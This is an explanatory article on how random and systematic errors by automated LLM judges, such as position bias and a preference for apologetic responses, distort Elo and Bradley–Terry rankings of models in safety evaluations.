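# Whether automated judges' errors bias pairwise model rankings in safety evaluations

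## How an automated judge's verdicts become a ranking

Safety evaluations of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) test how a model responds to prompts that invite harm, such as requests for misinformation or for abuse aimed at a person. People can read the responses and decide which ones are harmful, but this is slow and expensive, so researchers often use an automated judge, which is a classifier or a second language model that labels or compares other models' outputs. They then use a chess rating formula, or a similar one, to combine the judge's verdicts into a ranking of models from safest to least safe. Every judge makes mistakes, and how a mistake affects the ranking depends on the steps that turn individual verdicts into a ranking.

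### One prompt, two responses

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that asks for ten tweets claiming that "chemtrails" are real. According to this conspiracy theory, aircraft spray chemicals on the public. If model A declines and explains why the theory is false, while model B writes the tweets, A's response is safer. A judge can reach that verdict in two ways.

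In pairwise judging, the judge sees a prompt and two responses, then picks the better response or declares a tie. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran eleven judge models on 2,303 pairs of responses to 576 prompts. They gave the judges two worked examples and allowed only three answers: response (a) is safer, response (b) is safer, or tie.

In pointwise judging, the judge labels or scores one response at a time. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), for example, six judge models answered six yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it was safe and whether it refused the request. Such labels can be converted into pairwise results between two models, A and B. If the judge flags B's response as harmful and passes A's, A wins. If it flags both or passes both, the pair is a tie.

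The two routes can give rather different tables even when the same model is the judge. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 use both routes to judge answers to 80 two-turn questions, which test general quality rather than safety. When both routes produced a winner, it was the same one in 95 to 97% of cases. Agreement fell to 70% when ties were included, so most of the disagreement was over which pairs were ties.

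Pointwise labelling requires fewer judgments than pairwise comparison. With 20 models, each prompt produces 20 responses to label but 190 pairs to compare. However, pointwise labels are coarser. A vague harmful answer and a detailed set of instructions both get flagged, so the two tie. Zheng and colleagues also expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

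### From wins to Elo scores

Suppose the judge compares models A and B on 200 prompts and records 120 wins for A, 20 for B and 60 ties. A's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, usually counting a tie as half a win, so here it is (120 + 30) / 200, or 75%.

The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, explains such a win rate by giving each competitor a strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

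P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

Only the difference a − b matters, since adding the same number to both strengths changes nothing. An Elo score is the same kind of strength on the scale that chess players use, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If p is the chance that A wins, the conversion is

Elo gap = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p)).

If A wins 75% of comparisons, its odds of winning are 3 to 1. The base-10 logarithm of 3 is 0.477, and multiplying by 400 gives A a lead of about 191 points. The same change in win rate moves the lead more when the win rate is close to 0% or 100%. Four wrong verdicts in every hundred can turn a 99% win rate into 95%, which cuts the lead by about 287 points, whereas a fall from 54% to 50% cuts it by only 28.

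With more than two models, the evaluator looks for the strengths that make the whole table of wins most probable (a maximum-likelihood fit). The fit links the pairs, so results for two pairs imply odds for a third. If A has odds of 3 to 1 against B, and B has odds of 3 to 1 against C, the model implies odds of 9 to 1 for A against C, a lead of 382 points. When the judge's verdicts between A and C differ from those odds, the fitted strengths are a compromise among the three results. If C beats A most of the time, no set of strengths can reproduce all three results, because if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, A must also be stronger than C.

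The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model predicts exactly as many wins for each competitor as that competitor had. In a balanced tournament, where every pair meets equally often, the Bradley–Terry order is therefore the order of total wins, and a judge's mistakes can reorder the models only by changing those totals. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared ranking methods on human votes about response quality. The Bradley–Terry and win-rate rankings nearly matched in a dataset where eleven models had almost equal numbers of comparisons, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.91 on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose between two anonymous models. Some models in that dataset had 954 comparisons and others over 30,000.

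### Why the order of games can matter

Many leaderboards have computed Elo scores the older way, updating ratings after each game. Before a game, the formula gives model A an expected score E between 0 and 1, based on the current gap between its rating and its opponent's. After the game, A's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one game can move a rating.

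Elo ratings depend on the order of the results. For example, two models might start at 1500 with K = 32 and each win once. If A wins first, it rises to 1516 and B falls to 1484. A is now the favourite, so it loses about 17.5 points in the second game, more than the 16 it gained in the first, and finishes at 1498.5, three points behind B. If B wins first, A finishes three points ahead. A Bradley–Terry fit gives the models equal ratings in both cases because it uses only the number of wins in each pairing, not their order.

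In real tables, the effect is larger than three points and can change the ranking. *LLMEval* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shuffled 10,000 pairwise results on general quality ten times and recomputed sequential Elo scores with K = 32. GPT-4's rank moved between first and third. The paper also used a linear approximation to estimate how much a rating keeps fluctuating when one model is always better and the judge is right 70% of the time. The variance settles at about 1,514, a standard deviation of 39 points, and more games do not reduce it because the latest results always count most.

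Daynauth and colleagues advise against sequential Elo for ranking language models, but their evidence is mixed. In the Chatbot Arena data, Bradley–Terry preserved more of the consistent three-model orderings (77% against 68%), but Elo better predicted held-out results. Bradley–Terry is still the better choice for studying judge errors, because it removes a source of instability unrelated to the judge, the order in which comparisons are processed. *MemeArena* (2025), which ranks models by how well they analyse the harmfulness of memes, has judge models compare the analyses in pairs and supplements the sequential scores with a Bradley–Terry fit to reduce their dependence on order.

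### What ties do to the numbers

Some evaluators drop ties instead of splitting them. In the 200-prompt example, this leaves A with 120 wins out of 140, or 86%, and increases its lead from 191 points to 311, even though the verdicts are the same. *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models* (2024) uses another score for harmlessness, wins minus losses divided by all comparisons including ties, which gives A 0.5. This score equals twice the half-win rate minus one, so it always ranks models in the same order as the half-win rate.

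The number of ties depends on the judge and its instructions. The prompt in *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models* instructs the judge, GPT-3.5, to avoid ties as much as possible. Even without such an instruction, GPT-4.1 declared ties in only 4.25% of single-turn cases in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), a comparison on general quality. It also chose the opposite winner from humans in 1,102 cases. The paper links the two findings, noting that a judge that seldom declares a tie has to name a winner in pairs that people consider equal or equally poor, and that some of its other verdicts also favor the wrong response.

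Ties also come from a common remedy for position bias, a judge's tendency to prefer a response because it is shown first or second. Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the responses, and counted a win only if the same response won both times. Otherwise they recorded a tie. *TencentLLMEval* (2023) uses the same rule with GPT-4 as judge and reports Elo scores for eleven models, including a separate score for safety.

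The swap rule can also make a judge less accurate. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which also covers general quality, reports that the rule raised one judge's agreement with people by 4.7 percentage points on MT-Bench (the question set that Zheng and colleagues built), with smaller and statistically uncertain gains for other judges. On deliberately tricky pairs from another benchmark, LLMBar, it lowered every judge's score by between 3 and 13 points, because those pairs had clear right answers and the rule turned correct verdicts into ties.

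### Measuring a judge's mistakes

For a pointwise judge, the basic bookkeeping needs only a set of responses whose true labels are known. Suppose that people have labelled 100 responses as harmful and 100 as harmless, and the judge then labels all 200:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless responses | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful responses that the judge flags, here 80%, and the remaining 20% is the false negative rate. Specificity is the share of truly harmless responses that the judge passes, here 90%, and the remaining 10% is the false positive rate. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, here 0.70. This equals the share of harmful responses the judge flags minus the share of harmless ones it flags (80% minus 10%). A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge whose labels carry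 no information has a J of 0.

A judge can have high accuracy and still be useless for ranking models. If only 5 responses in 100 are harmful, a judge that labels every response safe is right 95% of the time, with a sensitivity of 0, a specificity of 1 and a J of 0. Every model would tie in a ranking built on its labels.

We can also use the table to work out what happens to the chemtrail prompt, assuming the judge's mistakes on the two responses are independent. The judge flags B's tweets and passes A's refusal with probability 0.8 × 0.9, so A wins 72% of the time. It gets both wrong 2% of the time, and B wins. In the other 26% of cases it gives both responses the same label, and the pair is a tie. If a tie counts as half a win, A averages 0.85 of a win when it deserved a full one. Mistakes like these, which favor neither model, narrow the gaps between models.

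A pairwise judge compares two responses instead of labeling each one, so it has no sensitivity or specificity in this sense. Papers usually report how often it agrees with another rater, but these figures are hard to compare because "error" can mean three different things.

A judge's error can mean disagreement with a human majority. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that their eleven judges matched the human verdict on which response was safer in 62 to 71% of pairs. Only half of the pairs had a verdict decided by a majority of three annotators. For the other half, which were about child sexual abuse, two specialists gave labels, and the more senior one's label decided the few disagreements. The annotators were also encouraged to pick the higher-quality response when both were equally safe, while the judges were told to declare a tie. Some of the 29 to 38% disagreement probably comes from that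 difference in instructions rather than from the judges' failure to assess safety correctly.

A judge's highest possible agreement is lower when it is compared with one randomly chosen human vote instead of the majority. If three people split two to one, a judge that always sides with the majority will still disagree with a random voter a third of the time. Zheng and colleagues measured agreement with single votes and found that, on first-turn answers, GPT-4 agreed with an expert in 66% of cases with ties included and 85% with ties excluded. Two human experts agreed with each other in 63% and 81% of cases, respectively. A judge that scores 66% on this measure may therefore be as good as a second human reader. If it agreed with a careful majority only 66% of the time, differences between individual voters would not explain the other third of its verdicts.

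Finally, a judge can give different verdicts on the same comparison. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant reran identical comparisons at temperature zero, a setting that should remove randomness, between 0 and 5.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. The changes mostly cancelled out, and no model's win rate moved by more than 0.6 percentage points. Consistent verdicts are not necessarily accurate. Mixtral 8x7B repeated every verdict and agreed with people on 65% of pairs, while GPT-4 Turbo, the least consistent judge, agreed on 67%.

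### An example from safety research

Rankings of this kind already serve as safety evidence, and they can rank things other than models. Researchers have used crowdworkers' choices to calculate harmlessness Elo scores for chatbots, while *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang et al., 2025) uses Elo scores to rank the values that a model's choices express. Its method, LitmusValues, gives a model 3,000 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. An automated labeller, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had listed the values behind each action and sorted them into 16 classes such as truthfulness, privacy and care. If the model reports a falsified drug trial instead of covering it up to protect sick children, that counts as a win for truthfulness over protection. Each value's Elo score is calculated from these wins.

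Chiu and colleagues then used the scores to predict behaviour. Across 28 models, those that scored higher for privacy tended to behave more safely on HarmBench, a separate test of harmful behaviour (a Spearman correlation of 0.51), while those that scored higher for care tended to behave less safely (−0.48). A labelling mistake in this design credits a win to the wrong value, and the error carries through to the prediction. Human annotators checked 150 of the dilemmas and rated the listed values at 4.25 out of 5 for how well they supported the action. This suggests the labels are good on average, but we can't tell from an average whether the mistakes favour particular values.

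### Order, gaps or uncertainty

Any ranking of models by an automated judge may be affected by random or systematic errors in the judge's verdicts. An error is random if its probability and direction do not depend on which model wrote the response, and systematic if it occurs more often for some models, response styles or positions than for others. The two kinds of error can affect a ranking quite differently, but agreement rates do not distinguish between them.

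Suppose careful human labels would give the result above, with 120 wins for A, 20 for B and 60 ties, putting A ahead by 191 points. If a judge favours B's style so strongly that A's win rate falls to 45%, B leads by 35 points and the order is wrong. If the judge's mistakes lower A's win rate only to 65%, A still leads, but by 108 points.

Or the judge might get every clear case right and choose at random whenever the responses are equally safe. A's expected win rate then stays at 75%, and only the uncertainty grows. The 95% interval for A's lead, which was about 150 to 237 points with the ties left in, widens to about 139 to 252. More prompts would narrow that interval, but with the judge that gives A 45%, they would only make the wrong order look more certain. So for any ranking based on an automated judge, the question is whether the judge's errors change the order of the models, only the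 size of the gaps between them, or only the uncertainty around the scores.

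## Mathematical results on random errors

The simplest kind of random error is a flip, where the judge picks the wrong winner with a fixed probability e < 1/2, whichever two models it is comparing. No real judge has such a uniform error rate, but this case can be solved exactly and shows most of the effects random errors can have on a ranking.

### The same flip rate for every pair

Say that model A deserves to win a share p of its comparisons with model B. The judge credits A with a win if A deserved it and the judge did not flip, which has probability (1 − e)p, or if B deserved it and the judge did flip, which has probability e(1 − p). The observed win rate is the sum:

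observed win rate = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

If model A's true win rate is p = 0.75 and the judge picks the wrong winner at random with probability e = 0.2, A's observed win rate is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.65. A still leads, but by about 108 Elo points instead of 191.

The formula appears in earlier work. *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) uses it for paid online annotators of uneven quality, replacing 1 − e with each annotator's reliability. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses it to train language models on preference data that contains mistakes.

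It is easier to read as a distance from 50%:

observed win rate − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5).

If a judge randomly flips each verdict with probability e, the difference between model A's expected win rate and one half is multiplied by 1 − 2e. When e is below one half, this difference shrinks but keeps its sign, so the better model still wins. At one half, the verdicts carry no information. Above one half, the judge is wrong more often than right, so the worse model wins. The formula also holds with ties if a tie counts as half a win and the judge flips only wins and losses.

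A pointwise judge with the same sensitivity and specificity for every model follows the same rule, with Youden's J in place of 1 − 2e. The judge in the earlier table had a J of 0.70, so A's margin over 0.5 shrank from 0.5 to 0.35, and A got 0.85 of a win instead of a full one.

Random flips shrink win-rate margins by the same factor for every pair, but they shrink Elo leads proportionally more when one model is much safer than the other. At e = 0.2, a true lead of 35 points (a 55% win rate) becomes 21 points, 60% of its size, while a true lead of 798 points (a 99% win rate) becomes 234, less than a third. At this error rate, two models compared directly can never be more than 241 points apart, because even a model that always deserves to win gets only 80% of the verdicts.

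### The cost in comparisons

Flips also make it harder to show that A is better than B at all. With n comparisons and no ties, an observed win rate q has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n). If we want the win rate to lie 1.96 standard errors away from 50%, the usual threshold for a 95% interval, we need

n = 1.96² × q(1 − q) / (q − 0.5)².

For a pair with a true win rate of 75%, 12 comparisons are enough with a perfect judge, and about 39 with a judge that flips one verdict in five. The cost climbs steeply as e approaches one half:

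| Flip rate e | Observed win rate | Elo lead | Comparisons needed | Largest possible lead between two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 191 | 12 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 70% | 147 | 21 | 382 |
| 0.2 | 65% | 108 | 39 | 241 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 70 | 93 | 147 |
| 0.4 | 55% | 35 | 381 | 70 |

These are minimum figures. A test of exactly that size would pass the threshold only about half the time, since chance can push the result either way. An 80% chance of passing requires a test roughly twice as large.

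Most of the increase comes from the smaller margin, which raises the number of comparisons by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)². At e = 0.2, that factor is 2.8. The rest comes from the higher variance of win rates near 50%. For close pairs, only the smaller margin matters. With a true win rate of 55%, the requirement rises from 381 comparisons to 1,064, which is 2.8 times as many.

The factor 1 − 2e also applies to a whole ranking. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, studied sorting competitors by their number of wins when every pair is equally likely to be compared. They did not assume that the win probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry model or any other. Counting wins recovers the full order with near certainty if neighbours in the ranking differ in average win rate by at least 8 × √(ln n / m), where n is the number of competitors and m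 is the expected number of comparisons for each. They also proved that no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The constants are too loose for planning an evaluation, but the scaling is useful. Halving the gap between neighbours quadruples the comparisons needed, and random flips multiply every gap by 1 − 2e. Chowdhury and colleagues found the same scaling for model training, where their bound on the error grows with 1/(1 − 2e) and the data needed to offset it grows with the square of that quantity.

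Random errors by safety judges could greatly increase the number of comparisons needed to rank models. The eleven judges that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested disagreed with people on 29 to 38% of pairs. If every disagreement reversed the winner, a ranking would need roughly 6 to 17 times as many comparisons as one made by a perfect judge. This probably overstates the problem, because some of the disagreements involved ties, and turning a win into a tie changes the score only half as much as turning it into a loss.

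### When the order survives

With two models, random errors preserve the order as long as the error rate e is below one half. With more than two, the result also depends on how often each pair is compared. If all pairs are compared equally often, errors shrink the gap between each model's average win rate and 50% by the same factor, as they do for a single pair, so no model overtakes another. The Bradley–Terry fit ranks models by total wins in this case, so given enough comparisons it produces the same order as it would with a perfect judge.

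Random errors can still distort the fitted strengths, because flipped verdicts no longer follow the Bradley–Terry model. In the earlier chain, A has odds of 3 to 1 against B and B has the same odds against C, so A beats C 90% of the time. At e = 0.2, A beats B in 65% of verdicts, as B does C. Under the model, those two results imply that A beats C in 77.5% of verdicts, but the observed figure is 74%. When no strengths match the data exactly, fitting gives the Bradley–Terry model whose predictions are closest to the data. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) confirmed this in simulations with up to 8,192 samples. More data brought the fitted strengths closer to those of that model but could not remove all the error in the predicted win probabilities.

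Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) prove in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that the closest Bradley–Terry model ranks competitors in the right order if the win probabilities have strong stochastic transitivity. This means that the competitors can be ordered so that a higher one does at least as well as a lower one against every possible opponent. Every Bradley–Terry model has this property, and so do many sets of probabilities that no Bradley–Terry model fits.

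Their theorem assumes unlimited data and uniform matchmaking, where every pair is equally likely to meet. Under those conditions the fit ranks competitors by average win rate, which is the true order if strong stochastic transitivity holds. The fit reproduces each competitor's average win rate, and with uniform matchmaking the average it predicts is the same increasing function of fitted strength for everyone, so competitors with higher win rates get higher strengths. The formal version also allows some competitors to play more than others, as long as everyone's opponents come from the same distribution. Rajkumar and Agarwal, in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*, had already shown that both the Bradley–Terry fit and a form of win counting reach an optimal ranking under a "low-noise" condition broader than Bradley–Terry.

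Tang and colleagues' guarantee still holds if the judge flips every verdict with the same probability e, provided e is below 1/2. A true win rate of p is then observed as e + (1 − 2e)p, which rises with p, so a model that did at least as well as another against every opponent before the flips still does so afterwards.

The guarantee does not hold under weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that the higher-ranked of two competitors win at least half of their direct comparisons. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. A wins most of its comparisons against each opponent, so it should come first. But A's average win rate is 55% and B's is 70%, so a Bradley–Terry fit puts B first. Even a judge that made no errors would produce this ranking.

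### Elo when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong

The Bradley–Terry model rarely holds exactly in practice, even without an automated judge. Tang and colleagues tested it on eight datasets and rejected it on all of them. Seven datasets came from games and sports, and the eighth came from Chatbot Arena, with about 1.5 million human votes on the general quality of 129 language models. Their standard test found no departure from Bradley–Terry in the Chatbot Arena data, but a version designed for denser data did. Strong language models in Chatbot Arena also tended to face strong opponents, with a correlation of 0.37 between the two ratings in a match.

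Elo still predicted results well. On the Chatbot Arena data, its average prediction loss (lower is better) was 0.6607, against 0.6611 for a system that gives each model several ratings and 0.6619 for one that tracks every pair separately. The departure from Bradley–Terry is real but makes little difference to predictions in that dataset.

*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* explains that each Elo update is a step of online gradient descent, a small change to the ratings that reduces the prediction error on the latest game. A standard theorem limits how much Elo's average prediction loss can exceed that of the best Bradley–Terry model chosen with hindsight. For N competitors and T games, this excess loss shrinks in proportion to √(N/T), provided that the step size also shrinks as games accumulate. The theorem does not require the Bradley–Terry model to be true, but it covers only predictions for scheduled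 games. Ratings can predict those games well and still rank two models that never meet in the wrong order.

Tang and colleagues give an example with five players. Player 1 beats player 2 in 99% of games, 2 beats 4 in 70%, 4 beats 5 in 51%, and 3 beats 5 in 99%. No other pairs meet. If players 2 and 3 did meet, player 2 would win 60% of the time, and the full set of probabilities satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. Yet the fit puts player 3 ahead of player 2 by 3.71 units of strength. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) converts one unit to 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points, so the false lead is about 644 points. In a simulation with 10,000 games, the two players' uncertainty intervals did not come close to overlapping, so someone looking at them would have no reason to doubt the order.

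### How flips reverse two models on a sparse schedule

In that example the true probabilities break the Bradley–Terry model. Random flips can cause the same kind of reversal when the true probabilities follow the model perfectly, as the following example shows (it is the author's own and does not come from a paper). Four models play three pairings, and no other pair meets:

| Pairing | True win rate | True lead | Win rate at e = 0.2 | Lead at e = 0.2 |
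|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against C | 99% | 798 | 79.4% | 234 |
| D against C | 90% | 382 | 74% | 182 |
| B against D | 90% | 382 | 74% | 182 |

A and B are never compared directly, so the fit compares them through C and D. A's true rating is 798 points above C's. B's is about 763 points above C's, since B is about 382 above D and D is about 382 above C. A therefore leads B by about 35 points and would win 55% of their direct comparisons. With flips, the fit puts A only 234 points above C and B about 363 above C, so B ranks ahead of A by about 129 points.

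The order reverses because flips shrink one large lead more than two smaller ones. In this example, even a judge that flips only about 0.3% of verdicts is enough to put B ahead. More comparisons on the same schedule do not help, since they only make the estimates of the shrunken leads more precise.

Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, prove that the fit converges to the true strengths under quite general schedules, as long as the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. Their error bound for a pair depends on how well the schedule connects the two competitors, so models linked by one long chain need more data than models linked by many short ones. With a perfect judge, the schedule above would therefore eventually give the right order, even though it is sparse. B comes out ahead only when flips are combined with a sparse schedule.

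A balanced schedule removes the problem. If all six pairs of the same four models meet equally often and e is still 0.2, A's average win rate is 69.1% and B's is 66.8%, so A stays first. Evaluators who cannot run every pair can instead compare each model with one shared baseline. The observed win rate against the baseline rises with the true one, so uniform flips cannot reorder the models. But the baseline has to be a fair basis for comparison, because the ranking no longer includes direct comparisons between the other models.

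### How often real judges flip

Two general-quality benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, use a fixed baseline of this kind. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) used both to measure the flip rate, which is how often judges change their verdicts on identical comparisons. Four judges each assessed the answers of ten models ten times, at temperature zero and with fixed judge versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main judge, had a flip rate of 4.9% on Arena-Hard and 5.3% on AlpacaEval 2. Across all judges, the rate ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7%.

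For the main judge, these flips largely averaged out, as the theory predicts for a shared baseline. Each top group that Ayyagari checked had the same members in all ten runs, and no model switched between beating the baseline and losing to it. Some adjacent models in the middle of the ranking swapped places. Rankings from the noisier judges were less stable. When two versions of Claude Sonnet were the judges, the top three or top five had different members in about half of all pairs of runs.

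Even with the main judge, four to six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were too small to distinguish statistically from zero. Ayyagari attributes this mainly to the limited number of prompts, which would leave the same gaps unresolved even if the judge never flipped its verdicts. Adding prompts would therefore help separate models with close scores more than making the judge repeatable would.

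A judge with a low flip rate between runs can still be inaccurate. On Arena-Hard, the Gemini judge and the two Sonnet judges put 18 to 29% of model pairs in opposite orders, though a length limit that cut off some answers affected these figures. When two judges order a pair differently, one of them must be wrong, and rerunning either judge would not reveal which.

Higher temperatures produce more flips. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a mean flip rate of 13.6% for single judgments at temperature 1.0, and warns that this can reverse the ranking of models whose scores on a 100-question benchmark are within 10 points of each other. A simple calculation supports the warning for small benchmarks. If model A should win 55 of 100 comparisons and the judge flips each verdict with probability 0.136, model B finishes ahead in about 11% of runs. If A should win 550 of 1,000, B finishes ahead in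 fewer than one run in a thousand.

Repeating each judgment and taking the majority also helps, but less than the uniform model predicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* estimates that about 10% of outcomes are wrong with three trials and 5% with eleven. If every verdict had the same independent 13.6% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong only 5% of the time with three trials and less than 0.2% with eleven. The likely reason for the gap is that flips cluster on a minority of questions where the judge is nearly undecided. Ayyagari found such a cluster directly, with a flip rate of about 40% on the items where the main judge's verdict ever changed.

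### Errors that depend on how far apart the models are

If judges waver mostly on close calls, a single flip rate for all pairs is the wrong description. Let e depend on the distance between the two competitors instead, but not on which of them is which.

The same number of flips matters more when one model is far stronger than the other, because nearly every flip then takes a win away from the stronger model. When the two are nearly level, flips go in both directions and mostly cancel. If the judge flips a fraction e of verdicts at random and the stronger model deserves to win a fraction p of comparisons, its win rate falls by e(2p − 1). At e = 0.2, the fall is 18 percentage points for p = 0.95 and less than one point for p = 0.52. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) makes the same point using the Bradley–Terry fit. Reversing one verdict changes the log-likelihood, which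 the fit maximises, by exactly the difference in strength between the two models, so the change is almost zero for a nearly level pair.

With a balanced schedule and plenty of data, random errors don't change the ranking as long as the observed win rate still rises with the distance between models, because strong stochastic transitivity then still holds. For the ranking to change, the judge has to become much less accurate as the difference grows. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C 92% of the time. If the judge makes no errors between A and B, flips 10% of verdicts between B and C, and flips 30% between A and C, then B's average win rate is 63.5% and A's is about 61%, so B ranks above A. Few judges are likely to behave like this, since a large difference is normally easier to see.

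When the number of comparisons is limited, however, it matters which pairs a judge gets wrong, even if the errors would not change the eventual order. Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all agreed with a simulated human on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. Some judges made errors evenly across the range, while others made them mostly on pairs that were far apart. As errors shifted towards the far-apart pairs, the correlation between the judge's ranking and the true one dropped sharply, even though these judges did better on close pairs.

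The effect persisted in several variants of the simulation. It was stronger when the strengths were spread evenly instead of clustered around the middle, because more pairs were then far apart. It was weaker when the judges chose at random on close pairs instead of contradicting the human. It also faded as overall agreement rose, because every judge then came close to a perfect ranking, so the simulation is most relevant to mediocre judges. The agreement rates that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant measured for safety judges are near the simulated level, where two judges with the same agreement rate could produce rankings of quite different quality.

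Brocai and Becker then tested six real judge models from three families. The judges ranked 200 school texts by how easy they are to understand, and 200 student essays by quality. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and its consistency was the share of pairs in which it picked the same text both times. Human ratings supplied the reference ranking and showed in which pairs the two texts were far apart.

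Across the 12 combinations of judge and corpus, consistency on the quarter of pairs that lay furthest apart correlated strongly with ranking quality (Spearman correlation 0.897). The correlation was 0.245 for consistency on the closest quarter and 0.559 for consistency over all pairs, which evaluators usually report. Neither of these two correlations was statistically significant.

Overall consistency can be a misleading guide to how well a judge ranks. On the school texts, the smallest Gemma model kept the same verdict in only 22% of pairs after the order of the texts was swapped, and in 9% of the closest pairs, yet its ranking had a correlation of 0.676 with the human ranking. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, was consistent in 78% of pairs, but its correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.691. GPT-5.4-mini was about as consistent as nano, at 80%, but its correlation was 0.825. Gemma's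 inconsistency did little harm because a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie, and a tie is nearly correct for a close pair.

The test has only twelve data points, and they are not independent because each judge appears twice. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that the test was weak and may have missed a moderate correlation for close pairs. Both corpora come from education. Brocai and Becker chose them because each text has a human score, which lets them measure how far apart the two texts in a pair are. They know of no dataset that would allow the same test on the question-answering and leaderboard comparisons for which people often use automated judges.

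## Experiments that add misleading features to safety answers

A judge's errors can also depend on how a response is written or presented. If a judge tends to pick responses that apologise, a model that often apologises wins comparisons it should lose or tie. Researchers test for such errors by changing a feature of a response that doesn't affect its safety, keeping the content the same, and rerunning the judge. Any shift in the verdicts beyond the judge's normal variation between runs must then come from that feature.

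These experiments show that a feature causes errors, but not how common the feature is in real outputs. Its effect on a ranking depends on how much more often it appears in one model's responses than in another's. If all models apologise equally often, a judge that scores apologetic responses higher gives them all roughly the same advantage. A changed verdict also counts as an error only if the feature is irrelevant to safety. That is easy to accept for the order of two responses, but less so for a fake citation, which could make misinformation more convincing.

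### Five features in pairwise comparisons

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran the main safety experiment of this kind, using the same 2,303 response pairs and eleven judges as in their comparison with human verdicts. The responses came from five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B. The judges were 2023 and 2024 models from the Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral families.

The researchers tested five changes to pairs of responses. Three were additions: an apology at the start, a reference to a made-up authority, and a friendly offer of further help at the end. They also had Command R reword responses at greater length without changing the meaning. The fifth change swapped the order of the two responses and left the text alone.

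Each feature went through two tests. The tie test pairs a response with an altered copy of itself, so the right verdict is always a tie. The score, which runs from −100 to 100, is the percentage of comparisons the altered copy wins minus the percentage the original wins. For position, the two responses are identical, and a positive score means that the judge picks the first one more often. A score of zero does not prove that the judge called ties, because a judge that picked winners at random would also score about zero.

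The win-rate test is closer to a real evaluation. It takes pairs of responses from two models, alters all of one model's responses and measures how much that model's win rate changes. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did this for each model in turn and averaged the two changes. When they tested features other than position, they also presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

Apologies and position had the largest effects. A positive number means that the judge favours the apology or the first response:

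| Judge | Agreement with people | Apology, tie test | Apology, win-rate test | Position, tie test | Position, win-rate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 71% | 66 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66% | 48 | 12 | 64 | 4 |
| Command R Plus | 62% | −2 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| Command R | 62% | −49 | −8 | −36 | 0 |
| Mistral Large | 68% | 39 | 1 | 0 | −12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65% | 40 | 5 | 1 | −1 |
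| Claude 3 Sonnet | 70% | 46 | 4 | −1 | −16 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 66% | 67 | 10 | −11 | −29 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | 97 | 15 | 5 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 83 | 13 | 0 | −15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 76 | 12 | 1 | −23 |

### What an apology is worth

GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy by a net 97 points in the tie test, choosing it almost every time. Eight other judges preferred it by 39 points or more. In the win-rate test, the largest shift was 15 points, again with GPT-4 Turbo.

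The effect is probably smaller in the win-rate test because two models' responses often differ in safety, which gives the judge another basis for choosing between them. An apology also cannot help in a comparison that the model has already won. If two models each start with a 50% win rate and no ties, either can gain at most 50 points, so a 15-point shift means that a net 30% of one model's losses have become wins.

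A 15-point shift raises a model's win rate from 50% to 65%, a lead of about 108 Elo points. The two models would be equally safe by the judge's original verdicts, so the whole lead would come from the apologies. The same shift would also put a model ahead if its original win rate was between 35% and 50%.

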